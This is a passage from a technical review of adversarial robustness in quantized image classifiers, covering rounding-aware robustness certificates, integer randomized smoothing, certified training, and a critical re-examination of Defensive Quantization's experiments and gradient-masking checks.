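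A search around ordinary test images at the standard radii found no such failures for normally trained float32 networks. But an adversary who controls the weights can produce them. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large numbers enlarge the rounding errors, which remain after the cancellation. At a radius of 0.3, the search refuted 24 certificates for this network. It refuted 370, or 7.9%, for a similarly modified CIFAR-10 network.

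Murray's remedy has the same additive form as the bound for activation quantizers. The certificate requires

m − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

where m is the computed margin over a rival class and L bounds how fast the exact margin can change. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every input within the radius. Both come from a layer-by-layer recurrence,

Dₖ = αₖ · Dₖ₋₁ + βₖ

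Dₖ bounds the error after layer k. The factor αₖ is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm, and βₖ is the new rounding error, which grows with the size of the activations entering the layer. Small spectral norms therefore limit both the growth of old errors and the activations that produce new ones.

These are worst-case errors, and a network's actual errors are often much smaller. Before deployment, one can also run the network in the more precise 64-bit format, measure the activations and the differences between the two runs, and use these measurements to tighten the bounds. The table gives the share of test inputs that each version certified as robust, whether or not the prediction was correct. EMNIST-ByClass contains handwritten characters in 62 classes, and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics.

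| Dataset | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | float32, worst case | float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

CIFAR-10 lost far more than the others. Murray attributes this to the task rather than the network's size, since the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while L·ε grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 inputs were about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass.

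In float16, the method certified nothing on any dataset. Its bound on the accumulated error in a sum of n products is roughly proportional to n·u, where u is the largest relative error of one operation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs and float16's u is 1/2,048, so n·u is 1.5 and the error bound exceeds the numbers being added. Integer hardware avoids this problem because it adds whole numbers exactly. But a quantized network still rounds its activations between layers, and an 8-bit quantizer on the range from 0 to 6 has wider steps than float16 throughout that range.

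### Randomized smoothing with integers

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without needing the network's Lipschitz constant. It adds random noise to the input many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, if the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the certified ℓ2 radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

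where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability function. For σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32.

The formula also holds for networks with jumps. Brau and colleagues explain that the smoothed probability of a class, after applying Φ⁻¹, is a 1/σ-Lipschitz function of the input for any underlying classifier. When an input moves slightly, some of its noisy copies cross a threshold inside the network, but the share that do so changes gradually. Averaging over noise therefore restores, for the vote as a whole, the Lipschitz property that rounding destroys.

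Sampling Gaussian noise normally requires floating-point arithmetic, which some small devices lack. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, therefore developed IntRS, a version of randomized smoothing that classifies with integers only. Its noise follows a discrete Gaussian distribution, which takes values only on a grid, with the probability of each point x proportional to exp(−x²/2σ²). Storing rounded Gaussian noise in advance would also avoid floating-point sampling, but they argue that rounding changes the distribution in a way that is hard to account for in a proof.

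IntRS uses the same radius formula, with the discrete distribution in place of the normal one. The formula covers perturbations that stay on the grid, as changes to 8-bit images do. It uses a single distribution for every perturbation direction, although noise on a grid is not exactly the same in every direction. The discrepancy should be small when the noise is many grid steps wide.

Lin, Lou and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of floating-point smoothing, at four to five times the speed, on both ordinary processors and mobile devices. They tested on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 object categories. The guarantee is still probabilistic and requires a lot of computation, because it relies on estimating p_A and p_B from many runs of the network for each input.

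In a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, an undefended 8-bit network classified 91% correctly without an attack, compared with 93% for the full-precision version. PGD perturbations computed for the full-precision network lowered the accuracy of both, though slightly less for the quantized one. An attack designed for the quantized network could lower its accuracy further.

### Intervals and training for compressed networks

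Interval bound propagation handles rounding more directly. It represents each input value by an interval, such as 0.5 ± 8/255, and computes an interval that contains every possible value of each activation. For a unit that computes 2a + b, input intervals of half-width 0.1 give an output interval of half-width 0.3. The prediction is certified if the lower bound on the predicted class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score.

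A quantizer never reverses the order of two values, so rounding the two ends of an interval gives its bounds after quantization. With the 3-bit quantizer on the range from 0 to 6, the interval from 2.0 to 2.1 becomes the single value 1.714, so the perturbation disappears. The interval from 2.1 to 2.2 widens to 1.714 to 2.571. The additive Lipschitz bound allows for a full step at every activation, whereas the interval calculation allows for one only at activations that can cross a threshold.

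Intervals also suit the ℓ∞ budget, which limits each pixel value separately. But they ignore dependencies between values. For example, a − a is always 0, but if a can vary by 0.1 in either direction, interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width accumulates over layers, so training has to keep the final intervals narrow. The usual training loss for each image is computed from the lowest score the intervals allow for the correct class and the highest scores they allow for the others.

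Lechner and colleagues applied this approach to quantized networks as quantization-aware interval bound propagation (QA-IBP). In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) compared QA-IBP with their own method, CACTUS, which averages the training loss over a full network and compressed versions of it. The loss for each version combines ordinary cross-entropy with a certified part taken from SABR, an existing training method that ignores compression. The certified part computes intervals only in a small box around an adversarial example. The smaller box makes the intervals narrower, but the training loss no longer covers every allowed perturbation. Xu and Singh used a separate, more precise verifier for the final certificates.

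Gradients cannot pass through the rounding of weights, so CACTUS trains the network against bounded changes to its weights instead. These changes can stand in for rounding because rounding moves each weight by at most half a quantization step. Training searches for the change that raises the loss most, with no weight moving by more than η, and then reduces the loss there. Xu and Singh prove that if η is at least the step size and the search finds the exact worst case, the quantized network's loss cannot be higher than the loss that training minimizes. In practice the search is approximate, and the theorem covers weight quantization only.

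The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each cell contains clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Training | No quantization | float16 | 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-IBP | 36.78% / 22.53% | Not tested | 32.57% / 20.75% |
| SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 45.35% / 12.11% | 42.18% / 1.12% |
| CACTUS | 51.27% / 32.65% | 48.16% / 31.89% | 49.38% / 28.81% |

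Quantization almost eliminated SABR's certified accuracy, while both methods that account for quantization kept most of theirs. These certificates cover the whole ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, unlike the usual ℓ2 certificates. The loss of clean accuracy is large, since even the best network in the table misclassifies almost half of the clean images.

Two things make the comparison less certain. The QA-IBP figures come from Xu and Singh's reproduction, so a better-tuned version might do better. SABR's accuracy also falls surprisingly far in float16. Rounding to that format changes a weight by at most about 0.05%, which would not normally lower clean accuracy by seven points, so the way the experiments applied quantization may explain part of the fall.

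Certified accuracy depended strongly on the limit η. With η = 0.1, it was 36.27% before quantization and 16.72% with 8-bit integers. With η = 0.5, the figures were 28.50% and 27.86%, both lower than with the 0.25 used in the main experiments. Raising η, which prepares the network for larger changes to its weights, thus made certified accuracy less sensitive to quantization but lowered it in the unquantized network.

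## What did Defensive Quantization do, and what did its experiments show?

Lin and colleagues blamed the weakness of ordinary quantized networks on perturbations that grow from layer to layer, and they designed Defensive Quantization (DQ) to limit that growth. DQ rounds the activations and leaves the weights in full precision, so the activations of a 1-bit network in their experiments take only two values.

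### Ordinary quantization under attack

Lin and colleagues trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (a plain chain of 16 layers with weights) and a 28-layer wide residual network (Wide ResNet) ten times wider than the standard version. They attacked both with FGSM at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

Without an attack, the Wide ResNet reached 94.8% accuracy in full precision, 94.7% with 5-bit activations and 93.9% with 4-bit activations. Under attack, 5-bit quantization already reduced VGG-16's accuracy by 25.3 percentage points and the Wide ResNet's by 9.2, and measuring only clean accuracy would not have revealed the problem in either network.

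To find the cause, Lin and colleagues compared the activations A for a clean image with the activations A′ for its attacked version. They used the normalized distance

D(A, A′) = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

which measures the perturbation relative to the signal. For example, if the activations have length 50 and the attack changes them by a vector of length 5, D is 0.1.

Defensive Quantization computed the distance D for 128 random test images, attacked with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, after the first convolution, batch normalization and ReLU6 of the Wide ResNet. It then rounded the activations to 3 bits and computed D again. Rounding reduced D for budgets up to about 3/255 and increased it for larger ones.

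The real activations cannot be evenly spread between the quantizer's thresholds, because rounding would then enlarge the smallest changes most. Many of them probably lie at or near 0, where 3-bit rounding removes small changes but enlarges those that push a value just past 0.43.

In VGG-16, D also grew with depth, and it grew more when the activations had fewer bits. Lin and colleagues call this the error amplification effect. In their account, the perturbation starts out small enough for rounding to remove, but the layers amplify it until rounding makes it larger.

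Lin and colleagues' measurement only partly fits this account. At 8/255, the budget in their main experiments, rounding increased the distance after the first layer, before any later layer could amplify the perturbation. Keeping the perturbation at its initial relative size would therefore not be enough. The constrained first layer would also have to amplify it less than an ordinary first layer does, or move more activations away from the rounding thresholds. Either is possible, but they measured D only in conventional networks, so the evidence that DQ works by keeping perturbations small comes from its accuracy under attack.

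### The method

A DQ network consists of blocks with four steps: a convolution, batch normalization, ReLU6 and a uniform quantizer. Training minimizes

L = L_CE + (β/2) · Σₗ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖²

where L_CE is the cross-entropy loss and the sum runs over all weight matrices. The second term is the orthogonality penalty from Parseval networks, but DQ includes it in the loss instead of taking a separate step after each update. It also adopts the weighted averages from Parseval's residual blocks.

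The penalty applies only during training, so a trained DQ network needs no more memory or time for its layers than an ordinary quantized network.

Lin and colleagues aimed for a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in every layer, but their method does not enforce this. It applies the penalty to reshaped convolution kernels, which can understate the constant of a 3 × 3 convolution by a factor of 3, and batch normalization can rescale the output afterwards. They report neither the resulting Lipschitz constants nor any certified radius. DQ is therefore an empirical defence that can only be evaluated by attacking it.

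Defensive Quantization chose β by training 4-bit Wide ResNets with different values. Accuracy under FGSM rose as β increased to 0.002 and then slowly declined, which the paper attributes to an overly strong penalty interfering with training. Clean accuracy changed less. The paper does not mention separate validation images, so the choice of β may be slightly fitted to the test set.

### How much comes from the penalty and how much from rounding

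The main experiment varied the penalty and the number of activation bits separately. The table gives the Wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM with a budget of 8/255.

| Penalty | Full precision | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 30.2% | 19.0% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| β = 0.0003 | 41.8% | 39.3% | 39.8% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 43.2% |
| β = 0.0006 | 45.7% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 43.8% | 47.9% | 48.3% |
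| β = 0.001 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 49.8% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% |

Without quantization, the penalty raised accuracy from 39.3% to 49.1%, a gain of 9.8 points. Quantizing the network with β = 0.001 added 0.7 to 2.7 points. Most of the improvement over an ordinary full-precision network therefore comes from the penalty.

For an engineer who has to quantize anyway, the relevant comparison is between networks with the same number of bits. The benefit is much larger in that comparison. With 4-bit activations, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 19.0% to 49.8%.

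The evidence that rounding itself helps is weaker. With β = 0.0003, only the 1-bit network beat the full-precision network, and the five quantized networks averaged 40.7%, about a point below the full-precision result. With β = 0.0006, the quantized average equalled the full-precision result. Lin and colleagues report that quantization added 1.4, 2.6 and 2.7 points for the three penalties, but each figure compares the best of five quantized networks with a single full-precision one. Chance differences between training runs would tend to make the best of five look better even if rounding had no effect.

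With β = 0.001, all five quantized networks did better than the full-precision one, which is harder to attribute to chance. But all five comparisons use the same full-precision network, and Lin and colleagues report no repeated runs. If that network happened to train badly, all five gains would be too large.

*Defensive Quantization* suggests that coarser rounding helps more because it removes larger perturbations. The results for β = 0.0003 follow this pattern, but those for β = 0.001 do not, since the 5-bit network did best. Martineau (2019) described the improvement under attack as "small performance gains" in *Improving security as artificial intelligence moves to smartphones*, an article from MIT, where Lin and Han worked.

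### Stronger attacks and other defences

FGSM takes a single step, so Lin and colleagues also tested two attacks that search more widely. R+FGSM first moves every pixel value by half the budget in a random direction, then takes a gradient step with the other half. Their PGD attack used steps of 1/255, taking 2 steps for a budget of 2/255, 10 for 8/255 and 20 for 16/255.

Defensive Quantization combined its method (DQ) with two existing defences, feature squeezing and adversarial training. Feature squeezing reduces the colour depth of the input, here to 5 bits, and smooths it with a median filter. It was originally designed to detect attacks by checking whether these changes alter the prediction. The adversarial training used either R+FGSM or PGD. It drew a new perturbation budget each time from a normal distribution, took its absolute value and cut it off at 16/255. All these comparisons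 used DQ with 1-bit activations and β = 0.002.

The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255. The last two columns show results for perturbations computed on a separately trained VGG-16 and transferred to the network under test.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, transferred | PGD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 39% | 1% | 63% | 64% |
| Ordinary + DQ | 95.9% | 53% | 4% | 59% | 50% |
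| Feature squeezing | 94.1% | 35% | 2% | 62% | 70% |
| Feature squeezing + DQ | 94.9% | 48% | 6% | 62% | 70% |
| R+FGSM adversarial training | 91.6% | 52% | 43% | 89% | 91% |
| R+FGSM adversarial training + DQ | 94.0% | 63% | 50% | 91% | 92% |
| PGD adversarial training | 86.6% | 46% | 44% | 83% | 83% |
| PGD adversarial training + DQ | 87.5% | 53% | 50% | 86% | 86% |

Without adversarial training, DQ raised accuracy by 14 points under FGSM, which takes one large step, but by only three points, to 4%, under PGD, which took ten small steps. The main experiment on bit widths used only FGSM, so its accuracies near 50% greatly overstate how well those networks would resist a white-box attacker.

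Feature squeezing, whose colour reduction inspired DQ, lowered accuracy under FGSM from 39% to 35% and left it at 2% under PGD, although it did help against transferred PGD attacks.

DQ was more useful when combined with adversarial training. It raised accuracy under PGD attack from 43% to 50% with R+FGSM training and from 44% to 50% with PGD training. Clean accuracy also rose. At a budget of 16/255, accuracy under PGD attack rose from 11% to 22% with R+FGSM training but only from 20% to 22% with PGD training.

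No adversarially trained network had only the penalty or only quantization, so these rows do not separate their effects. In the Parseval experiments, the constraint made almost no difference to adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks under FGSM. Quantization may therefore have contributed to the gains here, but so may the stronger penalty or the different training attack.

The results on SVHN, the house-number dataset, used a smaller Wide ResNet with 16 layers. The budget is again 8/255.

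| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, transferred | PGD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8% | 42% | 5% | 62% | 58% |
| Ordinary + DQ | 96.7% | 45% | 10% | 63% | 60% |
| Feature squeezing | 96.3% | 34% | 3% | 61% | 56% |
| Feature squeezing + DQ | 96.2% | 42% | 6% | 63% | 59% |
| R+FGSM adversarial training | 96.6% | 53% | 30% | 74% | 83% |
| R+FGSM adversarial training + DQ | 96.6% | 59% | 47% | 80% | 89% |

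Here too, DQ alone gave little protection against PGD. But combined with R+FGSM training, it improved accuracy under PGD by 17 points, the largest such gain in either table, without lowering clean accuracy.

### How strong the PGD attack was

PGD took few steps, so it may not have been able to use the full perturbation budget. If it starts half the budget away from the original value, as R+FGSM does, then at a budget of 8/255 a pixel may start 4/255 below its original value. Ten steps of 1/255 can then raise it to at most 6/255 above the original, although the budget allows 8/255. At a budget of 2/255, a pixel may start 1/255 below its original value, and two steps can raise it to only 1/255 above, which is half of what the budget allows.

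The results at 2/255 confirm that the PGD attack was too weak there, so the PGD accuracies at this budget are certainly too high. On SVHN, the ordinary network kept 77% accuracy under PGD but only 74% under FGSM. The CIFAR-10 network with R+FGSM training kept 84% under PGD and 81% under FGSM. PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM, because it recomputes its direction at every step and FGSM does not.

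At 8/255, the PGD attack was strong enough to reduce the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 1%. Defensive Quantization (DQ) looks most useful when combined with adversarial training. With DQ, the networks trained with R+FGSM and with PGD both had 50% accuracy under PGD, but the R+FGSM network's clean accuracy was 6.5 points higher. Adversarially trained networks usually take more effort to attack, so this result needs a test with many more attack steps before one can rely on it.

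### The checks for gradient masking

Lin and colleagues knew that quantization can mask gradients and took three precautions. First, they computed gradients with the straight-through estimator, much as Athalye and colleagues had done to break other defences.

The second precaution was to avoid adversarial training with plain FGSM. A Wide ResNet trained that way kept 94.18% accuracy under white-box FGSM but only 51.65% under transferred perturbations, a clear sign of masking. With R+FGSM training, accuracy was lower under the white-box attack (51.65%) than under the transferred one (87.39%), as expected. The figure 51.65% appears twice, so one instance may be a copying error. The one for R+FGSM training agrees with the 52% in the CIFAR-10 table.

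The third precaution was to test all the networks with transferred perturbations. An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who does not, so if transferred perturbations do more damage, the white-box attack must be missing effective perturbations. Lin and colleagues concluded that DQ showed no sign of masking, because it consistently improved robustness against both kinds of attack.

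The CIFAR-10 results contradict Lin and colleagues' claim of consistent improvement. With ordinary training, DQ lowered accuracy in five of six tests, which covered two transferred attacks at three budgets each. Under PGD, accuracy fell from 64% to 50% at a budget of 8/255 and from 42% to 27% at 16/255. The exception was FGSM at 16/255, where accuracy rose from 36% to 40%. On SVHN and with adversarial training, DQ generally helped against transferred attacks. It also did better than ordinary quantization in a separate comparison by bit width, on which Lin and colleagues partly base their claim.

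White-box PGD was much stronger than transferred PGD, as it should be. At 8/255, DQ with ordinary training kept 4% accuracy under the white-box attack and 50% under the transferred one. White-box FGSM was suspiciously weak against the same network. At 8/255 the network kept 53% under white-box FGSM, more than the 50% under transferred PGD. At 16/255 it kept 42% under white-box FGSM, 40% under transferred FGSM and 27% under transferred PGD. An attacker would thus have done better with gradients from VGG-16 than with a single step along the network's own gradient. One long step can overshoot in any network, so the quantizer is not necessarily masking gradients, but these results are another reason to distrust accuracies measured only with FGSM.

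Comparing white-box and transferred attacks can reveal only severe gradient masking. The CIFAR-10 network with R+FGSM training and DQ kept 50% accuracy under white-box PGD and 92% under transferred PGD. A better white-box attack might lower the 50% to 30%, and the comparison would not have revealed that weakness.

Lin and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against this defence. An attacker could improve on the straight-through estimator, especially with 1-bit activations. If the two levels are 0 and 6, the quantizer jumps from one to the other at 3, but the estimator uses a slope of 1 throughout the range. The estimated slope is therefore the same at 2.9 as at 0.5, although a small increase changes the output by 6 at 2.9 and has no effect at 0.5. An attacker could instead compute gradients from a curve that is steep near 3 and flat elsewhere, take hundreds of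 steps and restart from many random points.

### Accuracy without an attack

The penalty also improved clean accuracy. In the main experiment, setting β = 0.001 raised it from 94.8% to 95.9% in full precision and from 93.9% to 95.8% with 4-bit activations. With 1-bit activations, it rose from 42.0% to 95.8%, so the ordinary 1-bit network had evidently failed to train properly.

Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller activations. Large activations make training difficult because many of them end up at the quantizer's upper limit, and the penalty keeps more of them within the quantizer's range. To test this, they trained 4-bit residual networks with ReLU6 and with ReLU1, which caps values at 1 instead of 6. In principle the two can compute the same functions, because dividing the scale in batch normalization by 6 can be offset by multiplying the next layer's weights by 6.

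| Training | ReLU1 | ReLU6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quantization | 93.49% | 94.41% |
| Defensive Quantization | 95.14% | 95.09% |

Ordinary quantization lost almost a percentage point of accuracy with the narrower range, while DQ lost none. This supports the paper's explanation, although the experiment does not directly show how many activations reached the limit.

An independent test gave less favourable results. In *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*, Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020) implemented the DQ penalty and measured clean accuracy after post-training quantization of weights as well as activations. They tried the penalty strengths that Lin and colleagues had mentioned and searched for a suitable learning rate. The table gives the number of bits for weights first, then activations.

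| Network and dataset | Penalty | Full precision | Moderate quantization | 4/4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | None | 92.49% | 79.10% (8/4) | 11.47% |
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | DQ | 91.51% | 86.30% (8/4) | 30.86% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | None | 93.54% | 85.51% (8/4) | 83.98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | DQ | 92.46% | 83.31% (8/4) | 82.47% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | None | 69.70% | 63.80% (6/6) | 0.30% |
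| ResNet-18, ImageNet | DQ | 68.28% | 62.31% (6/6) | 0.24% |

The penalty helped the quantized VGG-like network, which has no residual connections, but made ResNet-18 slightly worse throughout. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the ResNet-18 result to the strictness of the penalty, which pushes all singular values towards 1, including small ones that do no harm, and grows with the fourth power of the large ones. They think this probably hinders training.

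The quantized networks may have benefited less than in the original study because they were rounded after training, whereas the original study's weights could adapt to the rounding. Rounding cannot explain the full-precision results, in which the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 to 1.4 points on every network. Lin and colleagues had found a gain of 1.1 points on the Wide ResNet. The benefit for clean accuracy therefore seems to depend on the architecture or on other details of training.

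### Independent tests of robustness

No published work appears to have tested DQ with AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. However, *ODG-Q* (Tao and Wong, 2022) included DQ as a baseline for its own defence, which trains on perturbations carried over from batch to batch. The experiments used ResNet-20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10, with weights and activations quantized to 4 bits. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and PGD ran for 20 steps.

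| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, transferred | PGD, transferred | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 31.1% | 9.1% | 43.9% | 22.8% | 41 min |
| DQ | 84.7% | 45.9% | 24.3% | 41.0% | 29.7% | 46 min |
| Adversarial training, 5-step PGD | 72.1% | 53.4% | 54.5% | 45.7% | 44.0% | 365 min |

DQ improved accuracy by about 15 points under both white-box attacks and took only 14% longer to train. It was far less effective than adversarial training, which took nine times as long as ordinary training and lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. Results for transferred attacks were mixed, as in the original study. Transferred FGSM again damaged the DQ network more than white-box FGSM did.

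The attacks in this comparison were probably weak. Tao and Wong found that an ordinary full-precision network kept 21.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while in the tests by Lin and colleagues such a network kept 1% under ten steps. Tao and Wong's own defence kept about 81% under white-box PGD but only about 47% under transferred PGD, which suggests gradient masking. Their figure of 24.3% for DQ should therefore not replace the original 4%, even though their attack was longer.

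Defensive Quantization also reports results for ordinary networks trained with different numbers of bits, and these do not fit the diagnosis behind DQ well. Under PGD, accuracy fell from 21.2% in full precision to 18.7% with 8 bits and 9.1% with 4 bits, but rose to 17.8% with 3 bits and 24.4% with 2 bits. The ordinary 2-bit network resisted PGD as well as the 4-bit network with DQ did, and had slightly higher clean accuracy, at 86.0%.

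Other studies disagree about whether ordinary quantization makes networks more vulnerable. *RobustMQ* (2023), a benchmark of quantized networks, found most of them more robust than their full-precision counterparts at small perturbation budgets, and ResNet-18 became more robust as the number of bits fell. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found both positive and negative effects on robustness in earlier work on quantization without adversarial training, with DQ's baseline among the negative ones. Several researchers who combined quantization with adversarial training found that it helped, which matches the part of the DQ results with the largest gains under PGD.

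## Do quantized networks stay robust under stronger attacks?

Studies disagree about whether quantization makes networks easier or harder to fool, for two main reasons. Some quantized networks looked robust only because of gradient masking, and their accuracy collapsed when researchers improved the attack. The studies also differ in perturbation budget and in whether the networks were adversarially trained. At the usual budget of 8/255, quantized networks without adversarial training fail almost completely under a suitable attack, while adversarially trained ones keep most of the robustness of their full-precision counterparts.

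### Signs of gradient masking

Lin and colleagues checked for gradient masking by comparing white-box and transferred attacks. A gradient-free attack can serve the same purpose, because it too should never do more damage than a white-box attack.

A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so increasing the budget should never raise accuracy. With an ℓ∞ budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network then has to assign all images to one class, which is correct for a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set. With no limit on the perturbation, accuracy should fall to zero.

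More attack steps should also lower accuracy until the attack converges. If accuracy stays high no matter how many steps PGD takes, the network may be robust or its gradients may be useless to the attack, and other tests are needed to distinguish the two.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, applied several of these tests, most of them from Athalye and colleagues, to full-precision CIFAR-10 networks. One network, trained on FGSM perturbations of 16/255, kept 77% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255. This rise in accuracy with the budget is a clear sign of masking. PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 0% at both budgets.

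Passing the tests does not rule out masking. Gomes also tested a network trained with gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update. Under PGD, its accuracy fell from 11.5% at 8/255 to 4% at 16/255, and to 0% with no limit on the perturbation size. SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates a direction from random changes to all pixels at once, was less effective than PGD, leaving accuracy at 41% at 8/255. These results look normal, but AutoAttack reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 0%, compared with 11.5% under PGD.

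Some of the networks were trained with a penalty on how strongly their scores respond to small changes to the training images, which is similar in aim to a Lipschitz penalty. With the strongest penalty, accuracy was 63.5% on clean images, 13% under PGD and 10% under AutoAttack. The small difference between the attacks suggests little gradient masking, but the network was still not very robust. A network trained adversarially with PGD had similar clean accuracy and 27.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

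### Early reports of robustness

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, trained small MNIST networks whose hidden layers had weights and activations of only −1 or 1. They attacked these networks with FGSM at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, using gradients from either the network itself or a substitute model. The results for the largest networks without adversarial training were as follows.

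| Network | Own gradients | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binarized | 78% | 39% |
| Binarized, with rescaled activations | 16% | 54% |

The binarized network looks far more robust than the full-precision one until the attacker uses a substitute model. Its true robust accuracy is at most 39%, and a better attack might lower that bound. The rescaled version, which multiplies the activations by a small learned number, lost the apparent advantage under white-box FGSM, so the advantage did not come from having only two values per weight.

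Galloway and colleagues suspected two kinds of masking. One comes from large scores. A smaller version of the plain binarized network had scores about four times as large as the others did. With two classes and a margin of 5, a network gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.7%. If all scores are four times as large, the margin is 20 and this probability falls to about two in a billion. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks in proportion. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack by itself. But the computer may round the gradient to zero, and the attack then leaves the pixel unchanged.

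The other kind comes from the jumps in the binarized activations. Because of them, the gradient at one point poorly predicts the network's behaviour a short distance away, and rescaling the scores does not help.

Galloway and colleagues also tried drawing the weights of one layer at random each time the network ran. One such network kept 71% accuracy after 100 steps of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only 38% after 1,000 steps. Randomness slows an attacker down because the gradient changes at every step, but the attacker can recover a useful direction by averaging the gradient over many draws.

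With PGD adversarial training, the largest rescaled binarized network kept 85.6% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.3, and the full-precision network kept 85%. Under transferred perturbations, the binarized network kept 96.4% and the full-precision network 96.7%. In these tests, binarization made little difference to the robustness of an adversarially trained network.

In 2018, Rakin and colleagues reported that tanh-based quantized activations made adversarially trained networks much more robust. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in the appendix to *Defensive Quantization*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training and 2-bit activations, and used a separately trained VGG-16 for the transferred attack.

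| Activations | Clean | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.5% | 50.5% | 65.6% |
| Quantized, tanh | 81.6% | 71.0% | 61.6% |
| Quantized, ReLU6 | 79.0% | 48.9% | 59.4% |

The tanh network gained 20 points under the white-box attack but lost four under the transferred attack, which did more damage. Lin and colleagues attributed the gradient masking mainly to tanh itself. Tanh flattens towards −1 and 1, with its slope falling from 1 at an input of zero to about 0.01 at an input of 3, so the gradient shrinks as it passes back through several tanh layers.

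The ReLU6 network, which had activation quantization and adversarial training but no Lipschitz penalty, showed no sign of masking and was slightly less robust than the full-precision one. This suggests that the gains from combining Defensive Quantization (DQ) with adversarial training came from the penalty, either by itself or together with rounding, rather than from rounding alone. But those gains were on a different network, which had 1-bit activations, so the comparison is indirect.

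### Quantizing weights or activations

In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) trained CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks using 1 to 4 bits for either the weights alone or both weights and activations. They ran five attacks, including BIM, which is PGD without the random start, and ZOO, a gradient-free attack that changes one pixel at a time by a tiny amount and measures how the output changes. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 show where the masking occurs.

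| Attack | Full precision | Weights only, 1 bit | Weights only, 4 bits | Both, 1 bit | Both, 2 bits | Both, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 88% | 88% | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| FGSM | 12% | 11% | 19% | 66% | 19% | 18% |
| BIM | 7% | 7% | 8% | 66% | 6% | 6% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 3% | 5% | 6% | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% | 83% | 73% |

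Weight quantization had almost no effect. Networks with quantized activations seemed to resist ZOO, but other attacks defeated them. With the 3-bit quantizer on the range from 0 to 6, moving an activation from 2.0000 to 2.0002 has no effect, so ZOO measures a slope of zero. Moving it from 2.1428 to 2.1430 crosses a threshold and changes the output by 0.857, so the measured slope is about 4,300. Neither slope helps find a perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids the problem by using the straight-through estimator. SPSA changes all pixels at once and averages over many trials, which smooths out the jumps.

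The fully binarized network kept 66% accuracy under BIM but only 16% under the gradient-free SPSA attack at the same budget, so gradient masking accounts for most of its apparent robustness. Some of the rest may be real, since Carlini and Wagner's attack needed perturbations with an average ℓ2 length of 0.78 against this network and 0.58 against the full-precision one. But Bernhard and colleagues suggest that the binarized network's loss is harder to optimise, in which case a better search would find shorter perturbations.

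They also found that perturbations often transferred poorly between networks of different precision. Rounding may map a clean value and its perturbed version to the same level in one network but not in another, and the networks' gradients point in different directions. An attacker who has only a full-precision copy would therefore do less damage, but poor transfer offers no protection against someone who has the quantized network itself.

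### An attack that rescales the scores

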